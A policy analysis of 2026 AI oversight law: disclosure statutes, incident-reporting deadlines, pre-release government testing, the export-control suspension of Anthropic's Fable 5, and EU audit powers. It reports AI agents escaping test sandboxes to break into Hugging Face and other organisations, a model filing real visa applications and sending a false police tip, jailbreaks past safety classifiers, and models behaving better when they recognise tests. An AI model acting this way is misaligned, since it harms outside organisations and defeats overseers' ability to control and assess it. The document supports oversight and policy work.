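California argues on appeal that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in giving the public information (Weld, 2026, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares the summaries to an ingredient label. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually argues for stronger speech protections, has asked the court to apply a relaxed test to laws that make accurate information about products public. At the hearing on 18 November, the Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited their recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had not published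 a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

A win for California on AB 2013 would help SB 53 but would not settle whether SB 53 is constitutional. AB 2013 requires facts about data, whereas SB 53 requires assessments of catastrophic risk, which involve judgement and on which experts disagree. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the Ninth Circuit blocked a law requiring online services to report on their products' risks to children, because it made them "opine" on harmful content. Those reports were confidential, so sending a summary only to OES may not protect the state from the same argument. The court has also struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disputed the risk.

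California has some good replies. The children's law concerned judgements about other people's speech, but testing whether a model can break into a network involves no such judgement. SB 53 lets developers reach their own conclusions, so no developer has to say a model is dangerous when the developer disagrees. The state can also point to the legislature's finding, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), that voluntary reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. The framework is probably the safest of the three documents from legal challenge, because the Ninth Circuit has suggested that a state may require companies to disclose policies they already have.

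Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements. The question about how many changes to training code a person reviewed would fit that advice. OES would learn more from the answer than from a company's opinion that the risk is low, and the question would probably be easier to defend in court.

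## Incident reports

In an incident report, a developer tells an authority that a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm or escaped control. This information is too urgent for a quarterly summary, so laws set deadlines of days or hours. But a deadline covers only part of the process. The company first has to notice the event and decide whether it meets the legal definition. It then has to tell the right authority in time. Afterwards, someone has to work out why the event happened, and other developers need to know the cause so that they can check their own systems. In 2026, most of the problems occurred in the first two steps.

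### Who knew what, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of its agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* dates the activity to 9–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It told the public the next day.

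Anthropic then reviewed its records of more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The earliest was in April.

In October, Anthropic disclosed a different kind of mistake. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, and the police criticised the company for taking about two months to detect and report it.

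| Incident | Event | Developer found out | Authority told | Public told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | EU authorities; date not given | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Claude models in three organisations' systems | From April | July | Not stated | 30 July |
| Anthropic model on the State Department website | May and August | Not stated | 8 October | 9 October |
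| Anthropic model's tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | 9 October |

The public may know of only a minority of such incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80. The others cited in his complaint include incidents involving Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation. Bonta also says that OpenAI gave too little detail about dozens of the incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). IBTimes UK cautions that the figure of 80 doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, which it said every major AI lab had identified (*California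 AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

### Slow detection

California's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, not the day it happens. In the Philadelphia case, suppose the model sent its tip on 15 July, Anthropic noticed on 25 September, and the company told the police on 5 October (the exact days are assumptions). Detection would have taken 72 days and notification another 10, so Anthropic would have met the deadline if SB 53 had covered the incident.

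The expert panel behind California's November recommendations wants to cut the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In the example, that would save eight of the 82 days. The change would help a lot if an agent was still running outside its developer's control, but it would do little about incidents that nobody notices for months.

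A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also favours companies that don't look for incidents. Anthropic found its three intrusions by reviewing its old test runs, and a company that never did so would have had nothing to report. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular, a security firm, had noticed odd network traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. The letter said that Anthropic had not addressed the first question when Casar asked it in August. A regulator would need the power to require answers to such questions.

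Detection doesn't guarantee a quick response either. California alleges that on 20 September, OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had left its test environment during a training run. The run allegedly continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

### What counts as an incident

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services |
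| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (pending) | Attempts to evade control, thefts of weights, dangerous abilities and some near misses | 7 days; sooner if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm | Secretary of Commerce |
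| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | Incidents outside structured testing | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security |

California's definition of an incident, as the National Law Review summarises it, covers stolen weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and any harm caused when a catastrophic risk materialises. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. Catastrophic risk means 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

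State officials said the Hugging Face incident didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Their conclusion fits that definition, since nobody is known to have been hurt and the reported damage was far below a billion dollars.

The deception clause is harder to judge. It excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, and it applies only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of its staff, so the exclusion might not apply. But the state would have to show a material increase in risk, and SB 53 gives no measure of that.

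Bonta's suit instead relies on public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, which carries penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a single failure to report, though only against large frontier developers. Bonta also wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, which would probably matter more than the penalties.

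The EU's threshold is lower. Under the AI Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Signatories to the Code of Practice have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The notice doesn't prove that the incident met the EU definition, because a cautious company might notify the authorities anyway.

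OpenAI's public statement on 21 July came before any of these deadlines. Counted from 20 July, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July, the EU's five days on 25 July, and California's 15 days on 4 August. A broader Californian definition therefore wouldn't have brought the news sooner, although it could have given officials a more detailed account. It would have mattered more for the incidents that OpenAI allegedly described only to investigators.

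When OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, it called for mandatory monitoring of models "under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face attack had happened during an evaluation, so the request addresses a gap that OpenAI had just exposed. The company also hinted that state laws could become the blueprint for a national standard, which would spare it from following different rules in each state.

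The proposal defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would qualify. The visa applications probably wouldn't, because the department said its systems were never compromised, and the police tip probably wouldn't either, because anyone can use a tip line. The wording also doesn't make clear whether a company would have to report what its monitoring found.

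Governor Newsom went further in September, when he asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The November recommendations support wider reporting, and legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December, according to CalMatters.

### Incidents that begin in a test

All four cases in the timeline began in tests, but until recently people mostly expected incidents to happen after release. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which draws on nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences, would create a mandatory regime only for models already in use.

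On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published federal guidance for such cases, consisting of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the controls that keep it under human oversight. An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident originates with the AI.

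Hoefer points out that an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The visa applications seem to fit the definition, since the model left its practice environment without being told to. If an outsider had tricked the model into filing them, the action would count as instructed under the guidance, so the trick itself wouldn't be a control incident.

The pending *AI Incident Reporting Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), from Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make some of this reporting compulsory. The Secretary of Commerce would designate the models it covers. Developers would have to report attempts by those models to evade oversight, deceive evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access. They would also have to report certain abilities, such as serious hacking, helping with weapons or speeding up AI research without prompting, even if nothing had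 gone wrong. The Secretary could fine a developer up to $2 million for each day of a violation.

The clause on evading control would exempt behaviour in a test only if the behaviour arose solely because the test was designed to elicit it, the model wasn't in production use, and the behaviour didn't indicate what the model would do in production. The Hugging Face attack would probably be reportable, because a test of hacking skill doesn't by itself lead a model to attack an outside company. It's less clear whether the visa applications would be reportable, because the model used a public form and may not have been trying to evade anyone.

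Moran also co-introduced Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which has a much broader exemption. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast. The Hugging Face attack began in such a test, so this exemption might exclude a repeat even if the bill covered unreleased models.

A good reason to exempt tests is that red-teamers make models misbehave on purpose, and a developer that had to report every success would have an incentive to test less. But this justifies exempting only behaviour that the testers were trying to provoke and that stayed inside the test. It makes little difference to an outside organisation affected by a model whether the model was being tested or used commercially.

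### Washington's October statement

On 9 October, Axios reported a statement from Jay Clayton's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, that AI companies must disclose and remedy incidents involving their models. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) says the statement called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The statement named no enforcement mechanism or penalties.

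No federal law imposes a general duty of this kind, so it is hard to see what would make the statement legally binding. The securities rule on cyber incidents gives listed companies four business days to disclose an incident once they judge it material, CNA notes. That rule fits poorly when a company's own model is the attacker and the loss falls on someone else. The president could try to use section 705 of the Defense Production Act to demand information, as long as that section remains in force.

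Clayton's later remarks suggest that the duty doesn't exist yet. On 17 October, he cited the visa applications as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). The task force had discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting two days earlier, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its leaders had nevertheless warned companies that they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

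A company might still comply, since it has other reasons to stay on good terms with the administration. But it has no definition or deadline to follow, and it can't know whether the government would treat a late report as a violation.

The task force may fill in some of these details. Emil Michael, who is designing its reporting system, described progress on national standards at a meeting on 12 November, according to UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due on 1 February 2027 if the period began with its creation on 4 October. Stan counts from the adoption of its charter on 15 October, which would make them due on 12 February.

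### Investigation and lessons

GovAI's policy brief, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations. Two would widen the reporting duty to include near misses and to cover models in training, evaluation and internal use. The other five mostly concern what happens after an incident becomes known.

Kara wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source of the attack four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If a victim can't tell whose agent it is dealing with, it doesn't know whom to ask for help, and the responsible developer may not realise it has anything to report. Kara would also specify which data developers must preserve. The federal guidance similarly calls for tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agents did, but it is voluntary.

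Kara would require an independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a standing agency for this in 2024. Kara writes that the investigations of the Hugging Face incident and some others produced concrete lessons, but were voluntary and limited in scope and left important questions unanswered. The EU rules don't require an outside investigation either, so OpenAI's notice to the EU didn't automatically trigger one.

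Another proposal is to try out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly, much as aviation protects pilots who report their own mistakes. The problem safe harbours would address, Hoefer explains, is that a report of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is useful for suing the company as well as for preventing the next incident.

Moran's bill would bar courts and agencies from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it. A prosecutor could still bring a case based on information obtained independently. The bill would also stop governments from using the contents of a report to regulate the company, although an agency could use them to prevent a risk to public safety. Those two provisions could easily conflict. If a report revealed a dangerous practice and an agency ordered the company to stop it, they would disagree about whether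 the order was regulation or prevention.

Finally, Kara recommends that developers plan how to fix failures, that someone check whether they have fixed them, and that the whole industry hear the lessons. OpenAI's experience supports the case for checking. In August, it described more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. The alleged escape on 20 September happened after it had introduced what it called security hardening.

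Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already agreed to share information privately with one another about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities. An incident such as a model filing visa applications by mistake doesn't obviously fit any of these categories. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how the companies use the agreement were unclear.

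From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly anonymised report on the critical safety incidents it is notified of. That report could be almost empty, because few incidents may meet the present threshold.

### Where to set the threshold

A low reporting threshold catches near misses but can bring an agency more reports than it can review. Raising the threshold keeps the number manageable, but the agency may then not learn of a problem until someone has been hurt.

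Anthropic's review found three incidents in about 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000. For a rough estimate, suppose that five developers each carry out that many runs a year, with the same rate of incidents. Suppose also that there are 100 near misses for each incident, that 5% of runs include some attempt to get around a restriction, and that an official spends six hours on each report and works 1,800 hours a year. Apart from the review's counts of runs and incidents, these figures are assumptions.

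| Threshold | Reports a year | Staff needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, injury or catastrophe | 0 | 0 |
| A model enters an outside system | 15 | Less than 1 |
| The same, plus near misses | 1,515 | 5 |
| Every attempt to get around a restriction | 35,250 | 118 |

On these assumptions, an agency could easily handle reports of near misses, but not of every attempt. Reading reports of every attempt would occupy almost two-thirds of the 184 staff that the Institute for Progress wants for CAISI. The concern that an agency would receive too many reports therefore seems to be a good argument against some very broad definitions, but a poor one for California's present threshold.

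Near-miss reports justify the five officials because near misses usually happen before a real incident. If a flaw causes a real incident about once in every 100 times it occurs, the chance that its first ten occurrences cause none is 0.99^10, or about 90%. An agency that spotted the pattern after ten near misses would usually be in time to warn other developers.

Which events developers must report depends partly on how a law defines a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, uses a broad working definition that covers events that could have caused harm but didn't. The federal guidance requires a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Moran's bill covers a near miss only if it would have posed a serious risk and if luck, or someone other than the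 developer, prevented it. If a developer's own safeguard stopped the event, the near-miss clause wouldn't apply, though the developer might still have to report the attempt as an effort to evade control.

Moran's test identifies cases where safeguards failed, which are probably the most urgent. It would miss a safeguard that stopped 50 attempts in a month but might not stop the next one. A monthly count of blocked attempts, with a full report only when the number jumped, would reveal such cases with little extra work.

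A sensible law would therefore set several thresholds. A developer would report within two or three days if a model affected anyone outside the company, send near misses in a monthly batch, and keep only a count of the attempts its safeguards stopped. CSET's proposal adds voluntary reports and reports from the public, which would help in cases like the intrusion at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face disclosed before the developer knew its agents were involved.

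The developer would still decide which category each event belonged in, and it would have an incentive to choose the least serious. An official who read only the reports couldn't tell whether an event classed as a blocked attempt had actually been an escape. To find out, someone from outside the company would have to compare a sample of the unreported events with the logs.

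## Government testing before release

The reports described so far all give officials the developer's own account. With pre-release access, government staff can run the model themselves and try things the developer didn't think of. How much they learn depends on what the developer gives them.

### What testers receive

At the lowest level of access, testers use the model as a customer would, with its safeguards on. If it refuses 90 of 100 hacking tasks, they learn that the safeguards block those 90 requests, but not what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

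To find that out, they need a version without safeguards. If this version completes 70 of the 100 tasks, the public's safety depends almost entirely on the safeguards working and on nobody stealing the weights. If it completes four, safety depends much less on either, although better tools might raise the score.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable, the version for general use, comes with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only selected cybersecurity partners received it. A tester who had only Fable couldn't have measured how well the underlying model could hack without the classifiers.

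Testers can't answer some questions by prompting a model. They may need internal documents to find out whether the developer trained the model on similar tests, or whether the version they tested is the one customers will get.

| Testers receive | They can judge | They still can't tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model with its safeguards | How well the safeguards resist the attacks they tried | What the model could do without safeguards |
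| A version without safeguards | What the model can do with the testers' tools | Whether the safeguards would stop an attacker |
| Both versions, and details of the safeguards | How much ability the safeguards block, and where they are weak | Whether the developer trained the model on similar tests |
| Internal documents and logs as well | Whether the test results are representative | What the developer left out of its records |

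### The American and British testing bodies

CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. It gets access to models through agreements with their developers. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, covered major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. According to the news digest SenX AI (2026), CAISI announced on 5 May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to testing, and it had done 40 evaluations by then. Meta was not in either group of developers.

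The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does similar work and also depends on agreements, because no British statute entitles it to a company's models. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the institute, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of tasks. Anthropic warned at the launch that narrower jailbreaks would probably exist. Three days after the launch, the US government restricted the model because of a narrower jailbreak.

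### Thirty days, if the developer agrees

Executive Order 14409, signed a week before the Fable launch, was supposed to set up a regular process for such testing. The testing is for covered frontier models, those above the NSA's classified threshold for cyber ability. Under the order's text in the Federal Register, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

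The period ends when the partners receive the model, though people often describe it as 30 days before public release. If a developer gave the government access on 1 March, the partners could receive the model on 31 March and the public some weeks later. Thirty days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer three days and still be taking part.

An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days for the review. Trump planned to sign that draft on 21 May but dropped it after talking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to Politico and LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. Another unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

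The order's clause against licensing limits only what the order's own section on frontier models can authorise. A later section expressly preserves the powers that departments have under other laws. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer still waiting on day 31 couldn't sue under it.

### The Fable suspension

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, it received a letter from Lutnick requiring a licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Bloomberg obtained the letter, and News Times (2026) reprints part of its report. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The letter came from the Commerce Department and imposed a licensing requirement, although DW describes a White House order to suspend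 the models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited one. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had shared only verbal evidence. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified withdrawing a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

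Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the ...", not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He wouldn't confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said CAISI does that for the department.

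Anthropic tested whether the bypass gave an attacker anything new by giving other models the same tasks. At least three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried (at least eight, including its own small model Haiku 4.5) could write the same exploit. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

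The comparison was sensible because a bypass matters only to the extent that it adds to the tools attackers already have. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and its post doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 99% figure or any results from CAISI's tests. If CAISI really thought the original safeguards were so strong, it is hard to see why the controls were necessary, unless Commerce had evidence it didn't share.

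On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, which Lutnick confirmed. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that this followed a set of security commitments by Anthropic. The company's post includes several commitments, such as giving officials earlier access to models and safeguards, but doesn't describe them as a condition for lifting the controls.

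Press reports vary from two to three weeks on how long the episode lasted. By Anthropic's dates, the controls lasted 18 days and Fable was unavailable for about 19 days, until 1 July.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

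A company probably isn't exporting a model when someone abroad types a question and gets an answer, since the weights never leave the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as outside its rules. Mayer Brown adds that a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that Congress doesn't think BIS has it now.

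Commerce could reply that foreign users can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* offers a good counterexample from ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version that a computer runs, yet giving the compiled version to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export under the regulations.

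The military intelligence rule is also a poor fit for a letter that applied to foreign persons from every country. The procedure was also questionable. Two Democrats and two Republicans wrote on 18 June to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act, whether other models had the same ability, and who would decide when to restore access (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one.

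Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on them. If these arguments are right, Commerce would have had a stronger case for controlling the weights than access. The weakness of its case for controlling access made little practical difference, because Anthropic complied the same day.

### What "voluntary" meant for OpenAI

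OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable was still offline, after showing the government its plans and the model's capabilities. At the government's request, it first released the model to "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company called this a short-term step and said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

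Press reports suggest closer government control than OpenAI's statement does. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), citing The Information, reports that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. Under that arrangement, OpenAI would need permission to serve each customer, rather than just telling officials who its customers are.

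By 8 July, OpenAI had confirmed that GPT-5.6 would become available the next day, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported this as the administration lifting its restrictions. A White House official disputed that the government had given OpenAI any approval or clearance, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies".

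That is probably legally correct, but Kessler described the situation differently at the July hearing. A member asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward if the process was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's pathway.

A rough calculation shows how even a small chance of a shutdown could be enough to make a developer cooperate. Suppose that cooperating delays a release by 13 days, and that refusing carries a chance p of a 19-day shutdown. A day of shutdown harms the developer more than a day of delay, because customers already rely on the model, so assume that it does five times as much harm. Refusing is then as bad, on average, as 95p days of delay (19 × 5 × p). A developer would do better to cooperate if it thought p was above 13/95, or about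 14%. After June, a developer could easily have thought p was higher than that.

OpenAI was therefore legally free to choose, but it chose two weeks after Commerce had forced a rival's models off the market. No framework existed yet, since the order gave agencies until 1 August to write one. OpenAI couldn't have known how long a review would last or what would count as passing.

### The secret framework

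Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies finished the framework on time, but the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An official told CBS News only that industry partners would come to the White House to discuss it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by 9 September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published, and that developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview. Unlike smaller companies, large ones that had seen the rules could plan a release around them.

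De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review such models and keep the technical tests classified. She wants governments to publish which kinds of abilities trigger a review, the deadline for completing it, the criteria for choosing early users, and how to appeal. About 100 organisations had early access when she wrote in August, and nobody outside the process knew how officials had chosen them. She would also let the developer release the model once the deadline passed, unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why.

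The reasons for keeping the benchmark secret don't apply to the review procedure. An attacker would probably gain little from knowing that a review lasts 30 days or that a company can appeal. A published deadline would also protect officials from suspicion that they were delaying a review to punish a company. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in court with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply chain risk.

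The public may also learn less from the tests. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to De Mooy. That leaves companies to describe what the government found, as Anthropic did with CAISI's opinion of its safeguards.

### Compulsory review in Congress and in China

The pending American AI Security Act would replace the voluntary process with a legal duty. Representative Josh Gottheimer announced it on 18 September and introduced it more than seven weeks later, although some local coverage calls the announcement the introduction. The Commerce Department would write the rules. Developers would have to give the NSA the covered model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. According to MeriTalk, the review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as serious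 cyber threats, so its scope would be wider than the executive order's.

The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. A developer that substantially modified its model would need a new review, so one that did this every two months could have a model under review almost continuously. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but a dangerous model could be released because an understaffed agency ran out of time.

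Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. He has a point about clearances, since an outside tester can't compare a model's abilities with secret intelligence about what attackers are trying to do. But the NSA's expertise is in signals and computer security, and it would presumably need help to judge whether a model could help someone develop a biological virus. Gottheimer also says in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation".

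Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company tests the model on large sets of questions, including ones it should refuse to answer, and submits the results. Local officials also put questions to the model. In practice the filing works much like a licence, because a company that needs one can't properly launch until the regulator accepts it.

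The Chinese tests mostly cover the content of a model's answers, especially political content. A model could pass them by refusing to discuss forbidden subjects and still be very good at breaking into networks. The American bill would test for the more dangerous abilities, but not for the content of ordinary answers. China's system shows that a government can test many models before launch if it standardises the questions, though developers can also more easily train a model to pass a fixed set of questions.

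### What tests before release can miss

Time limits matter most when people have to do the testing. If testers try 300 independent attacks and none succeeds, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attacks would work, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. If each attack takes an expert an hour, one person would need seven and a half working weeks. A team of eight could finish in a week but would learn about only one kind of attack. Automated tests are much faster, although people still have to design them and check surprising results. The Congressional Research Service warns that the order's review period may be too short to identify some risks.

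Each test also applies to only one version of a model. Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards within three weeks of releasing it, so the thousands of hours of earlier testing were no longer of the exact version customers were using. Holding models for testing creates a security risk, because government systems that contain details of unreleased models and their weaknesses are attractive to spies. A spy who broke into one agency could get information that would otherwise require breaking into several companies.

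A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks artificial. If a model would misbehave in 5% of real situations, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, testers would see misbehaviour in only 1% of tests (0.2 × 5%). A more capable model might recognise more tests, so its score could improve even if its behaviour in real situations stayed the same or got worse.

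Testers can reduce this problem by building tests from records of real work and by reading the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. They need more than ordinary access to do either. Even then, the written reasoning may omit things that affect the model's behaviour.

These reviews can miss models that a company uses only internally. The executive order counts its 30 days back from a release to partners, so a company that plans no such release has no date to count from. The Chinese measures apply to services for the public. The American AI Security Act would require review before release or deployment, so its effect on internal models depends on whether "deployment" includes a company's own use. A review timed to release would have come after OpenAI models had already attacked Hugging Face.

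## Auditors, inspectors and demands for documents

An authority needs the power to demand documents or access to the model if it wants to examine a developer when no release is due. The European Commission has the strongest such power now in force over frontier models. Its AI Office was allowed to start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests later that month.

### From a letter to a fine

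If the AI Office doubted that a developer was properly monitoring the use of its most capable model, it would start by sending a letter. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets European Commission officials request the technical documentation that developers must already keep, and any other information they need to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's lawyers can reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

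If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can itself evaluate the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel.

It can demand much more access than government testers get under voluntary agreements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and allows "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Officials can also make the developer switch off any logging of their work, because the developer could otherwise read the testers' questions and train its next model on them.

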